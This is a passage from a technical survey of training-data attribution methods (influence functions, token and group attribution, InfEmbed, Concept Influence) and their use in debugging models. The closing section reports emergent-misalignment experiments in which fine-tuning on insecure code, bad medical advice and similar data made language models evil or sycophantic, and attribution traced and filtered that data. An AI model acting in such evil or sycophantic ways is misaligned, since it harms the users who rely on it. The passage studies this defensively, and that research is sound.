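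| Most harmful | Scores near zero |
|---|---|
| The plot is a mess. 3/10 | The film is a bore. |
| The jokes fall flat and the film drags. 2/10 | The songs are a chore and the plot is thin. |
| A dull film. 4/10 | A weak script ruins the film. |
| The acting is a disgrace. | The villain is a cliché. 2/10 |
| The sequel is a waste of a good cast. 3/10 | The ending is a letdown. |

The next table counts the reviews that contain each feature.

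| Feature | Most harmful | Scores near zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| "a" | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| "is" | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| "film" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Any numeric rating | 4 | 1 | +3 |

In the harmful reviews alone, "the" and "a" are as common as ratings. Subtracting the second column removes them and leaves the ratings. Highlighting can also exclude them. If the highest-scoring word is the rating in four of the harmful reviews and "disgrace" in the other, "the" and "a" aren't counted.

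Both routes depend on how the developer defines a feature. A program that treats "3/10", "2/10" and "4/10" as different words would count the first twice and the others once each, making the pattern much less obvious. Ten reviews are also too few to rule out coincidence. If five of the ten contain a rating, four or more of those five would fall in the harmful group by chance about 10% of the time.

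The comparison reviews are those with scores near zero, not those at the bottom of the ranking. When scores can be positive or negative, the examples at the bottom have the strongest influence in the opposite direction. If ratings matter in both positive and negative reviews, they could be common at both ends of the ranking, and comparing the two ends would miss this pattern.

### Ratings in film reviews

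Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the displays on a real artifact of this kind. Some IMDB reviews mention a score from 1 to 10, and changing that number often changes a classifier's prediction. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and used 100 test reviews that all contained a rating. A method succeeded on a test review if the five words it ranked highest included a number from 1 to 10. For the word counts, they used the top and bottom 10% of the training reviews, or 1,000 for each test review.

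The table also gives the results of a second test, on word overlap between pairs of sentences.

| Method | Rating in the top five words | Top word occurs in both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Influential examples, all words weighted equally | 0% | 32.0% |
| Gradients on the test text | 64% | not applicable |
| Integrated gradients on the test text | 78% | not applicable |
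| Relative influence with gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence with integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Relative influence with a discriminator | 48% | not applicable |
| Distance with gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
| Distance with integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Distance with a discriminator | 99% | not applicable |

The 0% for influential examples looks worse than it is. It comes from a program that counts every word equally, so words like "the" probably fill the top five. The figure doesn't measure whether a person reading the reviews would notice the ratings.

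The best combination, at 99%, retrieves reviews by distance and compares the words in the closest and most distant ones, much like the count above. It doesn't highlight anything, so much of the gain on this task may come from having a comparison set. But the discriminator reached only 48% with relative influence, possibly because the bottom of that ranking contains reviews with strong influence of the opposite sign.

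Results ranged from 48% to 99% across the combinations of scoring method and display. The discriminator was the best of the three displays when paired with distance but the worst when paired with relative influence. A developer looking for an unknown artifact can't tell in advance which combination will work, so 99% is an optimistic estimate of what they would achieve. Integrated gradients on the test review alone reached 78%, with far less computation than scoring the training set.

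A faster check also found the ratings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they correlate with a label in the training data, without using the model, and one of the top five was a number. This ranking can't show whether a model relies on a word, but it takes seconds, and a developer could run it before computing any influence scores.

### Words that two sentences share

The second test used sentence pairs, which the model has to classify by whether one sentence follows from the other. Models trained on such pairs often predict that it does when the sentences share many words, and the HANS test set was built to expose this tendency. In one typical pair, the premise says that a banker is in a tall building, and the hypothesis says that the banker is tall.

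Highlighting words in a HANS test pair can't reveal that the model relies on word overlap, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so any hypothesis word the method highlights is shared. Ordinary training pairs contain both shared and unshared words, such as the pair with the premise "The red oak tree" and the hypothesis "Red oak yeah". If the method highlights "red" and "oak" but not "yeah", and the same happens in pair after pair, a reader has reason to suspect that the model relies on overlap.

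Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 pairs from MultiNLI and sampled 1,000 pairs from HANS. For the pairs that the model wrongly accepted, they measured how often the top training word occurred in both sentences of its pair. For examples chosen by relative influence, highlighting raised this rate only from 32.0% to 37.9% or 39.5%. For examples retrieved by distance, the rate with highlighting was as high as 80.9%, but there is no figure without it. The training pairs closest to a HANS pair may already have more words shared between their two sentences, so it is unclear how much the highlights contributed.

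Even if the heatmaps highlighted exactly the right words, a person would still have to notice that those words occur twice. A word count over these pairs would return a list of unrelated words, such as "red", "oak" and "banker", because the artifact is a relation between words.

### Artifacts found for the first time

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also report two patterns that they believe are new. One is in a set of 25,000 tweets labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "non-toxic". They excluded words that appear in a hate-speech lexicon, then combined the scores of the remaining words for misclassified tweets. Training-feature attribution gave "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Feature attribution on the tweets themselves gave ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&". Masking any of these changed more predictions than masking a random word.

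The two lists share only "@" and "you", so looking at the training data added information. However, "white trash" is an insult, so a model that relies on the two words together may be working correctly. The list shows only single words, so readers can't tell whether "white" and "trash" came from the same tweets.

The other pattern is the "same as" form of question in BoolQ, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues had already noticed by reading influential examples. To check it, they took test questions containing "same" and used the discriminator to compare the 10 most influential examples with the 10 least influential. In half of the cases, "same" had one of the ten largest weights, which supported their guess. The pattern isn't an artifact by their own definition, because this form of question isn't associated with a particular answer in the data.

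### When the query lacks the artifact

Highlights in the training data have their clearest advantage when the query doesn't contain the feature. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained an image classifier to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the model often mistook the sheep in them for cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights the important regions of a test image, couldn't mark the missing square and mainly marked the sheep.

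Bacha and George instead ranked the training images by gradient cosine and differentiated that score with respect to each pixel. To reduce noise, they averaged the resulting maps over slightly altered copies of the image. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. They had also tried influence functions but found them less satisfactory, because outliers and mislabelled images often ranked highest.

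The maps depend on the query. For a training image with both a person and a dog, the person's region mattered most when the query showed a person, and the dog's region mattered most when it showed a dog. In another case, the model mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the most harmful training images contained both animals, and the map highlighted the dog. The influence score alone would not have explained why a training image containing a sheep hurt the model's prediction for a sheep.

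Bacha and George trained a model on the highlighted pixels to test whether they matter. They chose 50 test images from CIFAR-10 and, for each one, the 20 most helpful images that the model had not trained on. They then kept a share of each helpful image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average value, took one training step and measured the loss on the test image. Keeping the top 10% of pixels reduced the loss by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. The highlighted pixels clearly reduced the loss more than random ones for shares of up to 60%.

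That is reasonable evidence that the maps contain information, but the random control may be too weak. Random pixels are scattered over the image, whereas highlighted pixels could lie close together and preserve a recognisable part of an object. The complete image lowered the loss by 0.218, more than any selection of pixels did.

### The validation set and the saliency method

Highlighting doesn't help if none of the chosen queries exposes the fault. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this the biggest caveat to their approach. All 100 of their test reviews contained a rating, and they selected the HANS pairs for their overlap. If only 5% of a developer's validation reviews contained a rating, only about five lists in 100 would show it, even if the method found the rating in nearly all of those reviews. Someone who didn't suspect ratings could easily overlook them. The red square is a partial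 exception because the queries didn't contain it, but the validation set still had to include sheep without it.

Training-feature attribution also combines the errors of influence estimates and saliency maps. In the text experiments, Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed relative influence from BERT's last layer alone, where cancellation between examples can be severe. Bacha and George cite earlier work in which saliency maps could stay similar after researchers randomised a model's parameters, even though this erased what the model had learned. A developer can repeat this check by highlighting the same examples with a randomised model. If the same words are highlighted, they are poor evidence of what the trained model learned.

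Sindlinger and colleagues found that some influential examples don't contain the relevant feature. Highlights in those examples have to fall on other words, so a count of top words would mix these words with the relevant ones.

### Influence token by token in language models

Long training texts make highlighting even more useful for language models. A text of 512 tokens may contain a single relevant sentence. For several methods, the token scores come almost free. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of products of output gradients and inputs, gₜaₜᵀ, one for each token position t, so the influence score splits in the same way, as Liu and colleagues set out. In the sign convention used here,

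sₜ = −gₜᵀ R aₜ, and I(z, q) = Σ sₜ, summed over positions and layers

For the gradient dot product, R is the query's gradient for that layer. For K-FAC and EK-FAC, it is that gradient multiplied by the approximate inverse curvature. Liu and colleagues caution that this doesn't give a split for every attribution method.

The terms add up correctly, but they don't measure the effect of deleting a token. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* explains that the input aₜ carries information from earlier tokens and the gradient gₜ from later ones. If a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may be highlighted. The highlight also falls one position early, so when a text about George Washington is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the highlighted word is the one before it, "President". The paper finds the maps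 useful for locating the important part of a text, but the signs of individual tokens are not very informative.

The same paper also tries a more direct definition, the change in the trained parameters if one token were removed. For a token the model has to predict, removal means dropping its term from the loss. The researchers had no satisfying equivalent for a token the model reads as input, so they set its embedding to zero.

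They noticed that texts whose influence came from very few tokens often seemed irrelevant to the query. They divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values, and marked a text as spurious if the ratio exceeded 2/3. The ratio is 0.71 for two equally influential tokens and 0.58 for three, so the rule catches texts in which one or two tokens account for nearly all the influence. It remains unclear whether these texts reflect an error in the method or real influence.

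More recent work suggests that concentrated influence can be what a developer wants. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. Some facts were functions that always return the same value, and others were rules for sorting objects into queues by one attribute, such as whether a vehicle has stalled. The evidence for a fact was usually in a few tokens, and scores for whole documents averaged it with the rest of the text.

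The standard loss made this worse by directing the highlights to the wrong tokens. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

The gradient of the negative log-odds points in the same direction as the gradient of the standard loss but lacks the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. This factor is 0.01 for a token predicted with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for a token at 0.5. The standard loss therefore gives almost no weight to the tokens that the model has learned best. For one sorting rule, it highlighted the names of the objects and ranked the right document 1,499th of 1,500. The log-odds highlighted the words that state the outcome and ranked the document 12th.

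Yu and colleagues then scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In a test with 50 documents per fact and many distracting documents, the gradient dot product alone found 1% of the right documents. Using only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using the log-odds raised it to 35%, and using both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

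Part of this gain reflects the benchmark, which uses short, invented facts and single-token answers. On an outside set of facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With EK-FAC, accuracy fell by 30% under the original ranking and by 46% with both changes, so the new ranking had found more influential documents. Most of the improvement came from the log-odds, and keeping only the top ten tokens changed the result by at most six points in either direction.

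The factor 1 − p also helps explain why one setting doesn't suit every kind of debugging. It gives mislabelled examples high self-influence, which helps in finding errors. But a classifier that has thoroughly learned an artifact confidently predicts the labels of examples that contain it, so the factor shrinks those examples' gradients. By the same reasoning, using the log-odds might make them easier to find, although Yu and colleagues tested facts and rules, not artifacts.

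Other methods define a token's influence without splitting a gradient. Berdoz and colleagues train one copy of the model briefly towards the query and another briefly away from it, then compare the log-probability of each training token under the two copies. Their method mainly highlights first-person narration for a query about style, and its highlights for a factual query include the phrase "centered on the city of Rome". Like their score for whole texts, the token score has no sign.

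Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, score pairs of tokens, one from the training text and one from the query. They sample many parameter settings close to the trained ones and record the loss on every token at each setting. The influence of training token s on query token t is then

−Cov(Lₛ, Lₜ)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the score is negative and the training token is helpful. The method needs no Hessian and computes all the pairs at once, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for every token. However, its results depend on how well the sampling covers the nearby settings.

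In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". A search for repeated words would miss all three. These are selected examples, though. Two texts of 512 tokens have about 262,000 pairs of tokens between them, so someone investigating an unexplained error would still have to decide which links to look at.

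## Scoring groups and concepts instead of single examples

Highlighting splits an influential example into smaller parts, but researchers have also scored larger units, either groups of examples or whole concepts. If one clinic records every weight in pounds, a developer needs to know how that clinic's records affect the model together, because removing any one of them changes little. Most developers surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues also wanted to see as many examples at once as the tool allowed.

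### Adding up the scores

Group influence is the estimated joint effect of reweighting or removing a set of training examples. To derive it, give every example in a group S the same extra weight ε. The derivation then runs as before, except that the gradients of the group's members add up:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ₀), over the examples z in S

The influence of the group on a query is therefore the sum of its members' scores:

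I(S, q) = Σ I(z, q)

As with single examples, the predicted change in query loss from removing a group S is −I(S, q)/n. A developer who already has the individual scores can compute this for any group almost instantly.

A group's total score can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose one group of four examples has scores of +6, +5, −5 and −6, and another has scores of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. Both totals are zero, so a developer who compared only totals would dismiss both groups, although the first contains two strongly harmful examples.

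The sum also ignores how the members affect one another. In the earlier average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a query of 1, the formula predicts that the query loss rises by 2.25 if the 1 is removed, by 1.50 if the 2 is removed, and by 3.75 if both are. Removing both actually raises the mean to 6.5 and the query loss by 10.63. Even the true individual effects, 3.50 and 2.22, add up to only 5.72, because when only one low value is removed, the other still keeps the mean low.

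### How accurate are the sums?

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* compares the sums with retraining for logistic regression on five datasets, including the hospital records and the Enron emails. The researchers built 1,700 groups per dataset, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value or had similar features or gradients. Others were random, came from a single class, or had strongly positive or negative scores.

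The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often far off. The sums usually underestimated the effect, though not consistently for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The paper proves that predicted and actual effects stay in a bounded ratio in some special cases, such as removing several copies of one example, but it also constructs cases where this fails. The high correlations on these datasets are therefore not guaranteed to hold on others. Mixing small and large groups may also have made the groups easier to rank.

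Two further tests in the paper used groups that were already defined. In the first, each group held the examples labelled by one labelling function, a small program that labels training examples automatically. A function's influence correlated with the number of examples it labelled but not with its accuracy. In the second, each group held the sentence pairs written by one MultiNLI crowdworker, and influence did not correlate with the number of pairs the worker had written. When a dataset records where each example came from, a developer can rank the sources by influence without having to work out what the members of a group have in common.

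Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, compared groups of equal size and found larger problems. They also proposed a better estimate of how the parameters move. It divides the usual estimate by 1 − p, where p is the group's share of the training data, and adds a term for the difference between the group's curvature and that of the full training set. In the example of the average, two of the four values are removed, so p = 0.5. The influence function estimates that the mean moves by 1.25, and dividing by 0.5 gives the true movement of 2.5. The extra term is zero because every value has the same curvature.

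Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, left the parameter estimate alone and corrected the other error, which comes from treating the query loss as linear. If Δ is the estimated movement of the parameters and H_q is the Hessian of the query loss, they add

½ ΔᵀH_qΔ

Since Δ is a sum over the group's members, this term splits into one contribution for every pair of members. The table shows the effect of each correction when the 1 and the 2 are removed from the average.

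| Estimate | Predicted rise in query loss |
|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 3.75 |
| Sum plus the pairwise term | 4.53 |
| Corrected parameter movement | 7.50 |
| Both corrections | 10.63 |
| Retraining | 10.63 |

The last two rows match exactly only because the losses are quadratic and all have the same curvature.

For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the estimate of Basu and colleagues correlated better with retraining than the plain sum did when groups were large. When they removed more than 36% of the training data at random, its correlation was almost always at least 40% higher. For groups from a single class, it was at least 15% higher at every size. But for a network with two hidden layers, both estimates were too small and neither had a significant correlation with retraining.

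Heo and colleagues suggest that this failure occurs because a network's trained parameters may not change smoothly as the weight of a group changes, which makes a second-order estimate of their movement unreliable. Their own correction avoids the problem because the query loss is a smooth function of the parameters. They compared the estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9, and their correction ranked groups substantially better than the plain sum in all six.

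The pairwise term also explains the exception for harmful groups. If the query loss curves upward, the term is never negative, so it can only raise the predicted loss after removal. This increases the damage from removing helpful examples and reduces the benefit from removing harmful ones. The effect is strongest for near-duplicates, because their contributions to Δ point the same way. In logistic regression, a pair of similar examples contributes a positive amount to the term if their labels match and a negative amount if they differ.

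Near-duplicates also matter when a developer reads the influential examples. Heo and colleagues point out that the examples with the highest individual scores tend to resemble one another. When they chose training data for small models by these scores alone, the selections came from a few classes and worked less well than random ones. With the pairwise term, the selections were about as varied as random ones. A developer could use the term to pick ten influential examples that overlap less, though nobody in this study read the selections to look for a pattern.

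### Splitting a group with opposing effects

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues proposed measuring what a group's total leaves out. Their measure, Bregman information, is the average divergence between the members' estimated effects and the single effect that best represents them. For one query, it reduces to half the variance of the members' influence scores:

B(S, q) = ½ × the variance of I(z, q) over the examples z in S

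For scores of +6, +5, −5 and −6, this gives 15.25. For scores of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, it gives 0.0125. Both groups sum to zero, but this number distinguishes them.

To see which members pull in which direction, Choi and colleagues split the group into clusters. The distance between two members with gradients g and g′ is

(g − g′)ᵀ G⁻¹ (g − g′)

where G is the damped approximation of the Hessian. The procedure repeatedly assigns each member to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the mean of its members. A cluster's influence is the sum of its members' scores, so the clusters' influences still add up to the group's total. If the two harmful examples have similar gradients and the two helpful ones do too, the total of zero splits into +11 and −11. The clusters depend on gradients and not on scores, however, so the +6 and the +5 could end up apart if they affect the query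 through different parameters.

Choi and colleagues drew 100 random groups, each containing 10% of the training images of handwritten digits, and split each group into two clusters. They then computed each cluster's average influence on test images of each digit. In one group, the clusters had opposite effects on several digits. Across all 100 groups, the median cosine similarity between the two clusters' effects was −0.03, so one cluster's effects were little help in predicting the other's.

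They also used the clusters to improve the estimate, by weighting each cluster's contribution before adding them up. They chose the weights to account for the curvature that disappears when the group is removed. The table compares this with using one weight for the whole group. R² measures how closely the predictions match the reference values, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Share of training data removed | Median R², one weight | Median R², two clusters |
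|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The gain is clear for logistic regression and small for the networks, where one weight already worked well. A simpler version that clusters the raw gradients, without G, was almost as accurate and cut the time to split a group of digits from 59.4 seconds to 0.277 seconds.

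These tests used the PBRF as the reference, so the high R² values are weak evidence about retraining. The groups were also random, whereas a developer would usually be interested in groups whose examples have something in common. The most useful result for debugging may be that, in all three models, groups with more Bregman information tended to have larger errors in their summed influence. A developer can compute Bregman information from existing scores and treat a high value as a reason to look inside the group.

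### Clustering errors by their training causes

These methods need a group to start from. A developer with several hundred misclassified test examples may not have one, and reading a separate list of influential training examples for each error would take too long. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents InfEmbed, a method that groups the errors. It puts two test examples together if the training data influence them in similar ways, on the theory that the model gets both wrong for the same reason.

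The direct way to compare two test examples would be to list every training example's influence on each. With a million training examples, each list would have a million entries. InfEmbed replaces the list with a short vector called an influence embedding. It starts from an approximation of the inverse Hessian that keeps only its most important directions:

H⁻¹ ≈ M Λ⁻¹ Mᵀ

The columns of M are the directions, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the curvatures along them. The embedding of an example z is

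μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The dot product of a training example's embedding and a test example's embedding then equals the approximate influence score without its minus sign, so a positive value means that the training example is helpful. Two test examples with similar embeddings must also have similar lists of influences. The procedure has five steps:

1. Approximate the inverse Hessian. Wang and colleagues usually kept 100 directions, which they found with 500 products of the Hessian and a vector.
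2. Compute the embedding of every test example.
3. Cluster the embeddings with K-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats.
4. Pick out the clusters, or slices, on which the model has low accuracy.
5. Add up the embeddings in a slice and find the training examples whose dot product with the sum is most negative. These are the most harmful examples for the slice as a whole.

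In a variant, instead of choosing K, the user sets a rule for slices, such as at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy. The program then keeps splitting clusters into three until it finds slices that satisfy the rule or the clusters become too small.

The fifth step is an ordinary influence ranking with the whole slice as the query. InfEmbed therefore improves the choice of query, but the developer still has another list to read.

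A simplified case shows why errors of the same kind tend to end up together. If the embeddings use only the final layer and leave out the curvature, the similarity of two test examples is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · h(x)ᵀh(x′)

where y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, p holds the predicted probabilities, and h(x) is the model's final representation. Suppose a classifier of sheep and cows gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9. For a sheep mistaken for a cow, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), and the first factor for two such errors is 1.62. For a sheep mistaken for a cow and a cow mistaken for a sheep, it is −1.62. For one of these errors and a sheep that the model recognises with 99% confidence, it is only 0.018.

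This separates errors from correct predictions, but it can also separate errors with the same cause. A film classifier that relies on numeric ratings might call a positive review negative because it ends in "4/10", and a negative review positive because it ends in "8/10". These errors go in opposite directions, so InfEmbed would probably put them in different slices.

### Benchmarks and case studies

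Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on dcbench, a benchmark of 1,235 models with faults. Its creators introduced the faults through the training data by making one class rare, adding a misleading correlation, or corrupting the labels of one class. The score is the share of the top ten examples in a discovered slice that belong to the slice with the fault. The comparison method, Domino, clusters embeddings from a separate model trained on images and text.

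| Input and method | Rare class | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images, Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Natural images, InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images, Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical images, InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Medical time series, Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Medical time series, InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons. Its smallest lead was for misleading correlations in medical images, the case closest to a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

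The other benchmark, SpotCheck, uses synthetic images in which a model has to detect a square. The model has known blind spots, such as images with a particular background colour, which each method is meant to find. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its findings that are wrong.

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
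|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| InfEmbed | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Wang and colleagues consider this an improvement over PlaneSpot, but InfEmbed also had about twice as many false discoveries. Its lead in discovery rate, 0.06, is smaller than the 0.09 uncertainty they appear to report for it. The choice of clustering algorithm mattered little, since two alternatives to K-means had discovery rates of 0.92 and 0.89.

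Their most realistic debugging test used the bone-age X-rays. They added a tag, stripes or a blur to every training image of one class, children in mid-puberty, and left the test images unchanged. A network trained on these images made mistakes on test images from that class. For each of the three artifacts, InfEmbed returned two slices with at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy, and the worse one consisted of mid-puberty images. About 80% of the most harmful training images for that slice had the artifact.

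Every mid-puberty training image had the artifact, so the 80% figure shows only that most of the harmful images came from that class. This is a useful warning, because training images usually help with queries from their own class, but someone still has to look at the images to notice the tag.

Wang and colleagues also looked for faults that nobody had planted. They applied InfEmbed to a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics and made 475 errors on 7,600 test articles. Nine slices had an accuracy of 10% or less. The model classified only 3% of the 452 articles in these slices correctly, so they held more than 90% of all the errors.

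In one slice, the model classified 45 business articles as world news. The examples mentioned Britain, Nigeria and the Ivory Coast, so the researchers suggested that the model might treat any article with a country's name as world news. In another slice, most of the articles had the label "science/technology" but the model predicted "business". These articles were about companies such as Google and Intel, and the labels may have been wrong.

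Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them by reading a few articles, and they don't report how often correctly classified business articles mention a country. Sorting errors by correct and predicted topic might have produced similar groups without influence scores, since with four topics there are only 12 ways to confuse one with another.

Clustering by influence is more useful when a slice combines different kinds of error. In a test with 5,000 ImageNet photographs, one slice contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks, which sorting by class would have kept apart. The most harmful training images came from various classes, but Wang and colleagues saw a clock hand in all of them and concluded that the model treated clock hands as similar to snakes. They had to find this pattern by eye, which they list as a limitation of their method.

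### Who names the clusters?

Language models could take over some of this work, and researchers already use them to describe other kinds of cluster. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini reads sentences from a cluster of reasoning steps and writes a title and a description. The prompt specifies that the description should be precise enough for someone to recognise new examples and should include what the category leaves out, which makes the description possible to test.

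Counting can also produce a label. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) clusters pieces of text by how a model's loss on them changes during training. A program labels each cluster with the smallest set of parts of speech that accounts for 70% of its four-token samples. The researchers then refine the label by hand, using the most frequent tokens and the ten examples closest to the cluster's centre.

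A label that fits the examples at the centre of a cluster may not fit the rest. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) checks this for twelve clusters of tokens in their contexts, grouped by a measure called susceptibility. For each cluster, it lists 30 random samples and marks whether each one matches the cluster's theme. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the samples matched, and only one had a match rate below 75%. Some mismatches were still related to the theme, such as a year in a cluster of months and seasons.

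None of these clusters comes from influence scores, so it is unclear whether language models would do as well with influential examples. The task could be harder, because a cluster of months has an obvious theme, but influential examples may share a theme that has nothing to do with the error. Ruis and colleagues also found that Command R+ often used vague labels to describe influential documents.

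A description also needs a comparison set. Suppose a language model describes the slice of business articles as "mentions a country", and this description fits 27 of 30 random articles from the slice. If it also fits 24 of 30 business articles that the classifier got right, it explains very little. If it fits only 6 of them, the developer has a guess worth testing. The developer should include articles from outside the slice when prompting the language model for a description, then check the description on articles that weren't in the prompt.

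### Scoring a concept

With Concept Influence, a developer names the behaviour at the start, rather than after clustering the examples. Kowal and colleagues designed the method for general tendencies of language models, such as flattery.

The derivation of the influence formula works for any smooth function of the parameters, not only the query loss. Kowal and colleagues replace the loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. Let a(x) be the activations at one layer when the model reads the text x, and let v be a direction in the space of those activations that represents the concept. The strength of the concept is

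f(x) = vᵀa(x)

and its gradient takes the place of the query gradient:

I(z, v) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

If this score is positive, extra weight on z strengthens the concept. (Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign.)

The direction v can come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from activations. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The method still needs a text x, so the researchers averaged the gradients over several of the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait strongly.

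### Faster approximations

Concept Influence takes about as much computation as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues derived cheaper versions. Let J(x) hold the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, the gradient of the concept is J(x)ᵀv and that of the training loss is J(z)ᵀg. The simplification then has four steps:

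1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes −vᵀJ(x)J(z)ᵀg.
2. Replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix too, which leaves −vᵀg. The text x no longer matters.
3. Replace −g with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer that the model would have given before fine-tuning. This is the projection difference.
4. Drop the model's own answer and keep only vᵀa(z). This is the vector filter.

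The second step discards a lot, and the third relies on a rough correspondence between gradients and activations. The fourth can also change the ranking. Suppose the concept strength is 3.0 in one training answer and 2.8 in the model's own answer to the same prompt. For a second prompt, the strengths are 1.0 and −1.0. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, but the projection difference is larger for the second (2.0 versus 0.2) because the model has more to learn from it.

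Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and about 13.5 days with Concept Influence. The times for the two gradient methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

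### Filtering harmful fine-tuning data

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. Another language model then rated the answers for two traits, evil and sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

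They ranked the training examples with each method, removed the most or the least influential ones, and fine-tuned the model again. For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the 10 to 20% of examples with the highest scores could make the model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1, and the model trained on the selected examples scored about ten times as high.

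The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the maths data, where the connection between a wrong sum and an evil answer is less direct, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. The ranking of the methods also changed with the trait. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. In Llama3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction. The insecure code caused no misalignment in that model, so there was none to trace.

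Retraining makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of lists. But Concept Influence uses a direction that specifies which trait matters, information that an ordinary influence function lacks. Part of its advantage may come from this extra information rather than from a better estimate of influence.

The methods also helped with OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations in which about 2 to 3% of the data is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When Kowal and colleagues used the vector filter to keep only the 5% of examples it ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept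 more than 10%.

### Grouping the results by feature

A ranking by concept is still a list of examples, and Kowal and colleagues warn that people who read such lists can miss patterns or see what they expect. To summarise the list, they grouped training examples that activated the same feature in a sparse autoencoder from a separate language model, then added up the influence in each group. The features have short descriptions, such as one about the history of slavery and race relations. A language model usually writes such descriptions after reading texts that activate the feature, so this method comes close to naming influential groups automatically.

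In their example, the fine-tuned model answered a query about taking revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. With ordinary influence functions, the top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. With Concept Influence for the evil trait, they concerned slavery, conspiracy theories, crime and criticism of society. The second list fits the trait much better, although it comes from a single query that the researchers chose to show. They also report that its top feature had nearly 2,000 times the influence of the first list's top feature, but this ratio means little because Concept Influence measures changes in a concept's strength, while ordinary influence functions measure changes in loss.

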